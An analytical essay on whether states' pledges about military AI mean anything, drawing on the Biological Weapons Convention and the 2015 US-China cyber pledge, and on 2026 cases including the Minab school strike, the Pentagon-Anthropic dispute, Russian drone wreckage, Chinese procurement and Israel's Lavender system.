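In 2026 the United States kept the term "responsible AI" but changed its meaning. Secretary Hegseth said "Gone are the days of equitable AI" and defined responsible AI as "objectively truthful" AI that the department uses securely and lawfully, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Yet the Pentagon's five principles remain in place, and one of them requires AI to be "equitable", in the sense of minimising unintended bias. Hegseth was probably attacking diversity policies and not accuracy, but his statement leaves programme managers with conflicting guidance on whether AI must be equitable.

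The Department of War's 2026 memorandum also tells staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. The Pentagon has called both this approach and its 2020 principles responsible, although the principles would lead a cautious official to delay a system that behaved unpredictably and the memorandum would lead the same official to field it.

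The term "human-centric" came from civilian policy. Liivoja describes a 2019 Japanese government document in which the term covered respect for basic rights, using AI to expand human abilities instead of replacing people, and avoiding technological divides. Little of this is easy to apply to weapons such as missiles. China has its own version, a "people-centered approach", and has offered to discuss the concept with other governments, which suggests that its meaning is not settled. Without a definition, a drone that kills enemy soldiers could count as human-centric because it keeps its own side's soldiers out of danger. Britain is the exception because it requires its staff to assess the effect on everyone concerned, including the targets.

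Some qualifiers weaken a commitment more than others. NATO refers to human rights law "as applicable", which is fairly harmless because lawyers can argue about whether a law applies and courts can decide. "As appropriate" depends only on the state's own opinion. The 2026 REAIM text invites states to undertake confidence-building measures "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate", and either phrase alone would allow a state to undertake none.

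Negotiators use such phrases because no single level of human involvement suits every system. PRIO's *What kinds of human involvement are necessary in the use of AI-enabled* summarises an article by Jovana Davidovic, who argues that most proposals rely on vague calls for "appropriate human judgment" or "meaningful human control". She wants a clear classification of the purposes, types and targets of human involvement, which could make the promise more precise without requiring the same level for every system. For example, if an operator's purpose is to catch misidentified targets, a tester can count how many the operator catches. Recording the operator's name might be enough when the operator is there only to take responsibility.

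The table suggests how states could give these pledges some content. The rewritten version for "human-centric" AI follows British practice, but none of the others is an existing proposal.

| Pledge | Who makes it | Why it binds so little | A version that a state could break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to seek "absolute military advantage" | China | Nobody can say when an advantage becomes absolute | Field no more than a stated number of a given autonomous weapon |
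| "Responsible" military AI | The United States, its allies and others | Each state defines the word and can redefine it | Publish a list of uses that the state rules out |
| "Human-centric" military AI | Endorsers of the 2024 REAIM text | The text does not explain the term | Assess the effects on everyone concerned before fielding a system |
| Confidence-building measures "as appropriate" | Endorsers of the 2026 REAIM text | A state that does nothing complies | Hold one exchange on legal reviews each year |

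### Is an unverified pledge worthless?

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it places no burden on the sender and the receiver cannot verify it. Suppose half of all governments intend to keep a pledge. If signing places no burden on them, the insincere ones will sign too, and the chance that a signatory is sincere stays at 50%. Most pledges on military AI place almost no burden on signatories. If signing instead meant accepting a burden, such as opening a test site to visitors, and 90% of sincere governments signed but only 30% of the others, the chance that a signatory is sincere would rise to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%.

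Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, describe "norm signalling", in which a state publicly supports a norm to gain reputation or a seat in the discussion, without changing its behaviour. They list three conditions that help a norm spread: it is verifiable, important states find it acceptable, and somebody can enforce it. Opinio Juris warns that vague pledges can do harm by letting governments look active while they avoid binding rules.

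The cheap-talk argument is strong, but it addresses only a pledge's value as evidence about the state that makes it. Other people can use the pledge whether or not that state was sincere.

Diplomats use old pledges to write new ones. The eleven principles of 2019 grew into the longer Geneva text of 2026, and each REAIM document builds on the one before. Sweijs and Romansky draw on the political scientist Martha Finnemore's account of how norms can develop. In that account, a few advocates frame a norm, enough important states accept it that others follow, and eventually states act on it as a matter of course. Norms on military AI have many advocates but show few signs of the later stages, since the REAIM texts lost endorsers as they became more concrete.

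Domestic critics can hold a government to its own words. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is vague, but the Pentagon had already adopted it, so a Senate committee could propose writing it into law without inventing a standard. This depends on legislators and journalists who can challenge a defence ministry in public, so it works much less well in China or Russia.

Old pledges also make reversals visible. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reported that the strategy did not mention ethical AI and called the department's principles "conspicuously absent". The omission was noticeable because the department had listed its principles in 2020. But the same article gave the American standard as "meaningful human control", a phrase the Pentagon's directive does not use. Vague phrases are easy to confuse, and the government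 can easily rebut a critic who quotes the wrong one.

### A treaty that the Soviet Union broke in secret

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is a difficult case for defenders of unverified pledges. The treaty binds its parties never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents except in types and quantities justified by peaceful purposes, but it provided no inspectors. A party that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

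The Soviet Union helped to draft the treaty and violated it from the beginning. It expanded a secret weapons programme, much of it under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments had suspicions but little proof until a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

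Legal force did not make up for the lack of evidence. This is discouraging for military AI, because building a hidden mode into a drone takes far fewer people and buildings than running a biological weapons programme.

The lack of inspections hurt honest parties too. The United States had given up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969 but could not easily prove it. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later defected, wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating until he visited their former sites in 1991. Visits like those the REAIM text heavily qualifies can therefore be useful even if they verify very little.

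The Biological Weapons Convention still had some value. It banned the whole activity, so Yeltsin's statement was an admission that his country had broken a rule, and no government now openly claims a right to such weapons. A future leader could not make a similar admission about human judgement in military AI, because states never agreed on what level of it is appropriate.

### The pledge against commercial hacking

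In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi pledged that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage (quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*). The pledge was not legally binding and did not cover spying for military or political reasons. Freedom House (2015) doubted that it would work, because the two sides had not agreed on definitions or a measure of compliance, and victims can rarely prove who attacked them.

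Nine months later, the American security company FireEye published *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report on 72 groups it had tracked and believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. It found 262 successful intrusions by these groups from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them into American networks. Active intrusions fell from more than 60 in February 2013 to a handful in April 2016, according to CyberCureME's *Chinese hacking activity down sharply since mid-2014, researchers say*. Security executives and government advisers said that China seemed to be keeping its word, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

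The pledge is hard to credit for the decline in intrusions, because much of the decline came before China made it. FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents spoke. Intrusions dropped again shortly before Xi's visit, possibly because China wanted to avoid embarrassment during it.

FireEye offered other explanations. Xi was centralising the military's hacking units and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own ends. A 2013 report had publicly traced years of theft to one Chinese military unit. The United States then indicted five officers in May 2014 and, according to press reports, was preparing sanctions in 2015. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* reports that FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, cited the exposure and the indictments. China may have made the pledge in response to this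 pressure, in which case the pledge was more a result of the change than a cause.

Part of the fall may also be due to hackers hiding better. FireEye could count only the intrusions it saw, mostly through its own customers and products. After a report exposed one group's main hacking tool, the group built replacements that were harder to detect. Another group stopped attacking American targets but broke into organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan.

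The count also mixed commercial theft with ordinary spying, which the pledge allowed. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 groups still broke into company networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. One collected data on navigation software from an American technology company. Such software has both military and commercial uses, so FireEye could detect the intrusion but could not tell whether it broke the pledge.

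Other governments soon copied the pledge. Britain reached a similar deal with China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments 2015*, and the G20 reaffirmed the norm. Australia obtained a similar commitment in April 2017, as CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) recounts.

The restraint did not last, or at least was not complete. The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* discusses an American indictment of hackers at a Chinese company, Boyusec, whose victims included Siemens and the navigation company Trimble. Prosecutors said the technology stolen from Trimble had no military applications. In spring 2018 the US Trade Representative said that China had violated the agreement (Mitchell 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). That November Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was "well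 beyond the bounds of the agreement" (The Hill, *NSA official*), but he also said that the number of attacks had dropped dramatically (Reuters, *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*).

The U.S.-China cyber agreement suggests that unverified pledges can have modest value. China seems to have reduced its commercial hacking for a few years, under pressure that included a threat of sanctions. The Cipher Brief's *The U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* reports that many observers expected the change to be tactical and temporary, and they were largely right. Even so, the pledge gave American officials a specific sentence to cite when they accused China of returning to theft.

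Unlike most commitments on military AI, the pledge also covered acts whose victims held part of the evidence. A hacked company can call in investigators and publish what they find. Porter (2017) argues in *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control* that private investigators could make such agreements workable. After a drone strike, people on the ground can examine the crater and wreckage, which may show who built the drone but will seldom show whether a person chose the target.

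The cheap-talk argument is therefore mostly right about "absolute military advantage" and "responsible" AI, since nobody could recognise a breach of either. It is less convincing about a plain promise such as human control over a nuclear launch, because a defector or a leaked document could expose a violation, as Pasechnik did with Biopreparat. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an understanding on military AI after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. It falls short even of the 2015 pledge, because the two governments have published no common wording that either could cite against the other.

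## Does what states do match what they declared?

Public evidence seldom shows whether a state has kept its commitments on military AI. Most of these commitments are so loose that very different conduct would satisfy them. The clearest breach in the cases below is of the duty to verify a target before attacking it, which is much older than the commitments on AI.

In the table, "consistent" means only that the public evidence shows nothing the clause forbids, not that the state behaved well.

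| Case | Declared clause | Evidence, and who produced it | The state's reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Minab strike | Obey the law of war, including the duty to take precautions | Leaked findings, verified video and a UN mission's report | Has released no findings; rejects the UN report | Inconsistent, on the public evidence |
| United States, Minab strike | Use AI with care and train people not to over-rely on it | Unnamed officials, who disagree | Declined to comment on AI's role | Cannot be told |
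| United States, Anthropic contract | Appropriate human judgement over force | Public statements by both sides | Says it does not want weapons without human involvement | Consistent |
| Russia | Human control, in a form each state chooses | Drone wreckage that Ukraine examined | Apparently none to these findings | Consistent |
| China | Human control of all relevant weapons at all times | Procurement notices, state television and sales material | Repeats the clause | Cannot be told |
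| Israel | A responsible human chain of command | Unnamed Israeli officers, through journalists | Says people check every target | Consistent |
| Israel | Appropriate care in using AI | The same officers | The same | Cannot be told |
| Britain | Put principles into practice and publish information about it | The defence ministry's own directive | The directive is the reply | Consistent on publication; otherwise cannot be told |

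### The school at Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. That morning, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Other counts go up to about 180.

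In the Iran war, American forces used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the system helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven supported almost all of the American strikes, according to *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a Foreign Policy In Focus commentary.

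The first day's pace averaged one target every 86 seconds. That average does not measure how long anyone spent on a given target, because many teams work at once and planners may have prepared some targets long before the war.

The school seems to have become a target because of an outdated database entry. Crust News summarises the military's preliminary finding, which leaked in March. US Central Command, which ran the operation, took the coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency database that still listed the school as part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound, although a wall had separated the two for about a decade. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

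Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated data shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, explains that the mission blamed a reckless failure to verify the target, but thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case.

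The public evidence is already strong on whether the United States took the precautions it says it takes, though a criminal court would need much stronger evidence about what individual officers knew. The damaging finding came from the American military itself, and the US government has offered no other explanation that fits. President Trump first blamed Iran, but footage showed a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have.

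### What did AI contribute?

Accounts conflict on what part AI played in the strike. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the strike probably resulted from a human error common in wartime. Sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people. Later press reports citing US officials attributed the strike to over-reliance on AI as well as to outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. O'Connor, writing in late November, cited former officials who said that the AI-supported systems had largely performed as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

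These accounts can be reconciled. Suppose an analyst fails to update a record, the software lists the site with hundreds of others, and an officer approves it without opening the file. The original error is human and the software has worked as designed, but the officer has still relied on it too much. The Political Declaration's measure on training is meant to prevent such overreliance. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that armed forces mainly use these systems to generate as many high-value targets as possible, which would make careless approval more likely.

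Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly also ran Anthropic's AI model, Claude. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported. His answer is plausible, since a supplier to a classified system may see little of how its customer uses it. It also means that nobody outside the government, including Anthropic, can say what the model did.

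The useful evidence would be a record of what Maven displayed about the site, who looked at it and for how long. If such a record exists, the Pentagon has it.

Much of the public argument about Maven concerns its accuracy, which may not be relevant to the mistake at Minab. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, first published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. Those figures are old, and they measure object recognition, such as telling a truck from a tank. At Minab, the database had the building's location right, and the mistake was about what people used the building for. A better image classifier would not necessarily have caught that, but a simple comparison with a public map might have. Some targeting experts cited by The Decoder want software to make that kind of check automatically.

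Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. These changes are a sensible response to an outdated database, but the AI checks will do little good if nobody acts on their warnings. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendation.

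Some evidence goes against the wider American claim that AI helps to spare civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study of early American use of AI targeting in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm rose when the technology arrived and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The comparison can't isolate the software's effect, because the United States loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017 and carried out many more of them. But a government that presents precision as a reason to avoid new limits ought to be able to show that AI reduces civilian harm.

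### The inquiry that nobody outside can read

Nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had not published its findings. This shows how little an internal investigation proves to outsiders, even in a country with a free press.

- **March:** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said "we're still investigating", and Central Command declined to say whether AI had a role, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).
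- **April:** A general from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the report. Central Command then held on to it, according to lawmakers cited by KEYT, an American television station.
- **May:** The head of Central Command said that the investigation was "coming to an end", as Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported.
- **July:** Lawmakers demanded the findings, according to Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. An official told the Associated Press, in an account carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit.
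- **September:** The State Department said it gave no credibility to the UN mission's findings.
- **October:** Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would stay closed until after the elections of 3 November, Crust News reported, citing Bloomberg.
- **26 November:** The findings were still unpublished.

Crust News also describes a CNN report that nobody ordered the standard intelligence review. If that is right, the failure to learn from the strike may be easier to establish than AI's role in it.

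This delay breaches no American commitment on AI. The Political Declaration calls for defence personnel to be able to audit military AI, but it does not require anyone to conduct or publish an audit after civilians die. The Foreign Policy In Focus commentary proposes requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Such a rule would be easy to check, because outsiders could see whether the public accounting appeared.

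### A principle tested in a contract

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is unusual because it forced both sides to say in public what a general principle meant to them. Anthropic had a defence contract worth up to $200 million and did not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the company accept every lawful use.

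Amodei refused on 26 February. He argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though he did not rule them out permanently. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing, and AI could assemble them into a picture of any person's life.

The Pentagon's spokesperson, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides appeared to agree about conduct but disagreed about who could enforce that agreement.

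The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other defence contractors. The war on Iran began a day later, with Claude reportedly still in use. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public stand. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

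OpenAI meanwhile reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. The company says its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Unlike Anthropic's similar-sounding condition, this one depends on department policy, and Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon's conduct was consistent with its declared policy, because the policy never included the commitments Anthropic wanted. It is harder to reconcile with the department's principle that AI should have explicit, well-defined uses, since a contract open to any lawful use doesn't define any. The department could still define the uses later, for each system it builds on a model, but outsiders can't tell whether it does.

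Parnell's statement is less reassuring than it first appears, because the department refused to turn the same limits into a term that another party could enforce. It had a respectable reason, since a supplier's veto could endanger troops in wartime. But a foreign government has even less power to enforce the American pledge on human judgement than Anthropic had to enforce those limits.

### Russia: a computer in the wreckage

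Russia's forces have left more physical evidence than any other state's, because their drones keep landing in Ukraine. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service published its examination of the V2U, a small attack drone that Russia was using mainly around Sumy. The drone had a camera and a Chinese minicomputer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a module suited to running image recognition on board. Ukraine said the V2U could search for and select targets by itself.

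The parts are good evidence. Ukraine has an obvious interest in the story, but it published photographs of components that independent engineers can recognise. The claim about selecting targets is weaker, because the same computer could do at least three jobs:

1. It could compare the view below with stored images, so that the drone finds its way when jamming blocks satellite navigation.
2. It could keep the drone on a target that an operator has already chosen, after the radio link fails.
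3. It could look for a vehicle that matches a general description and attack it without asking anyone.

Only the last of these makes the drone an autonomous weapon under the Geneva group's September 2026 description. An investigator would need the software, and preferably the mission settings, to know which job the computer was doing on a particular flight. Even then, the answer might be different for another flight.

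On-board selection may also not work well in practice. Air Force Times quotes Matviyuk as saying that automatic targeting on drones in Ukraine captures fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Russian engineers presumably face the same problem, although an army that cares less about errors can field a less reliable system.

Russia does not appear to have responded to the Ukrainian findings. It counts limits on the type of target or the search area as human control, and its definition of an autonomous weapon may exclude drones like this one. Conduct that many governments would call a loss of human control is therefore consistent with what Russia has declared.

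Even complete human control can fail to protect civilians. In 2025 the UN commission of inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian drone operators in the Kherson region had committed murder as a crime against humanity by hunting civilians. The operators could see their victims through the drones' cameras. Russia denies that it targets civilians. If the commission is right, people chose to break the law that Russia says is sufficient, and a pledge on human control would have made no difference.

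### China: plans without a battlefield

China has not fought a war since militaries began putting AI in weapons, so outsiders have no wreckage to examine or casualties to investigate. They have to infer how China uses military AI from what the Chinese military tries to buy, what it shows on television and what Chinese companies sell abroad.

Procurement notices are the most informative of these. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, identified 343 AI-related contracts among Chinese military purchases in 2020, many for autonomous vehicles or intelligence analysis. Reuters' *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025) examined more recent notices, patents and research papers. It found a tender for robot dogs that would scout in packs, and many efforts to build drones that recognise and track targets with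 little human intervention.

A tender shows that an office wanted something, but not whether a supplier delivered it, whether it worked, or how a commander would use it. Tenders can overstate or understate what a military has, because ministries tend to advertise ambitious projects that fail and to keep their most sensitive successes secret.

In January 2026, Chinese state television showed a system in which a single soldier could supervise more than 200 drones. If 200 drones each found a target within the same ten minutes and needed the soldier's approval to attack, the soldier would have an average of three seconds for each decision. But the broadcast did not establish who would approve an attack. A swarm can divide search areas and avoid collisions by itself while leaving attacks to a person. The broadcast was also propaganda, meant to impress viewers, so it probably overstates what the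 system can do.

The evidence from exports is older but more direct. In 2019 Mark Esper, then US defense secretary, said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes. The best-known example is Ziyan's Blowfish, a small armed helicopter drone. Esper was speaking for a rival government, and advertising doesn't prove what the drones can do. Still, a company that thought its government forbade such weapons would be unlikely to advertise one to foreign buyers.

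When asked about its forces, China publicly repeats that humans must control all relevant weapons. None of the evidence disproves this, but the tenders suggest that the armed forces are buying the means to operate with much less human involvement than its diplomats' statement implies. That statement will be harder to maintain once those systems enter service.

### Israel: twenty seconds for each name

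The most detailed testimony about how officers use targeting software comes from Israel. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender, which rated people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. A separate system, the Gospel, proposed buildings as targets.

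According to the officers, the army had checked a sample of several hundred of Lavender's results and found about 90% of them correct. It then allowed officers to adopt the list without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve every name in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. These figures suggest that a person's approval at that speed is a weak check on errors, but they are only illustrations, since the army did not attack everyone on the list and the share of errors may have varied.

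The army denied that it uses an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It said the software is a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and that analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law.

Part of this dispute is about labels, because a database that ranks people could match both descriptions. But the two sides also disagree about whether analysts examined the evidence for each person, and the officers said they often did not. Their accounts are stronger evidence than an outsider's guess because the six had inside knowledge and described conduct that reflected badly on themselves. However, they are anonymous, and no independent investigator has published the system's logs.

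Both versions are consistent with Israel's main declared clause, which calls for a responsible chain of human command and control. Even in the officers' account, a commander set the rules and a person approved each attack. But 20 seconds would be very hard to defend as appropriate care. The officers described the first weeks of the war, in 2023, while Israel set out its position to the UN in 2025. Their testimony can therefore show how far past practice fell short of the standard Israel now describes, but not whether the army still works that way.

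### Britain: a duty done on paper

Britain is a modest example of a state that anyone can confirm did what it said. By endorsing the Political Declaration, it pledged to implement the declaration's measures and release appropriate information about doing so. A year later the Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its instructions to staff.

Britain has kept the part of its pledge about publishing, as a reader can confirm by comparing the pledge with the directive. The directive does not show whether project teams carry out the assessments it requires. The ministry could answer much of that question by releasing the number of projects under way and the number with a completed assessment.

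The corresponding shortfall among NATO members is in the United States, where the office for responsible AI is understaffed. Other governments know about the empty posts only because Congress's auditors publish their work.

### Why open societies look worse

The most damaging details come from the American and Israeli cases, partly because those countries are easier to investigate. Officials leaked the Minab findings to newspapers that could print them, members of Congress demanded the report by name, and Anthropic could sue the government and publish its objections. Israeli officers could talk to an Israeli magazine, even under military censorship. A Russian or Chinese officer who did the same would risk a long prison sentence, and no local newspaper would carry the story.

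Whoever controls the ground after an attack influences what evidence is recorded. Iran is a closed society, but it had a strong reason to film the ruins of the school, and a video from its semi-official Mehr agency helped to establish that Tomahawks had struck the area. Ukraine likewise displays Russian drones. Evidence about closed states therefore comes disproportionately from their enemies, and a state at peace produces very little evidence.

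A calculation with invented numbers shows how to adjust for this. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that a state is breaking a commitment. In an open state, a breach would come to light within a year 80% of the time, and in a closed one 10% of the time. A year passes without any report. The chance that each state is nevertheless breaking the commitment is:

open: (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

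closed: (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%

A year without a scandal is fairly good evidence that the open state kept its commitments, but almost no evidence that the closed state did. Counting scandals could also make the open state look worse even if it had committed fewer breaches. With the same odds of exposure, ten breaches in the open state would lead to eight scandals, while 40 in the closed state would lead to only four.

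The adjustment leaves suspicion of the closed state about where it started, so it doesn't justify assuming that China or Russia must be doing worse things than anyone has seen. It also doesn't excuse the open state, because the school at Minab was hit regardless of how many similar strikes elsewhere went unreported. A state can also become less open. The 80% in the example depends on officials who leak, auditors with access and published inquiries, and the Pentagon has so far not provided the last of these.

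How far to trust each piece of evidence also depends on who gains from it and whether others can test it. A photograph of a circuit board from Ukraine deserves more trust than Ukraine's description of the software on it. The Iranian prosecutor's count of 156 dead is somewhat more credible because it is lower than the 168 that Iranian state media reported. Anonymous American officials who blame human error may be right, but their institution had just made Maven a permanent programme and would prefer that Maven not be blamed.
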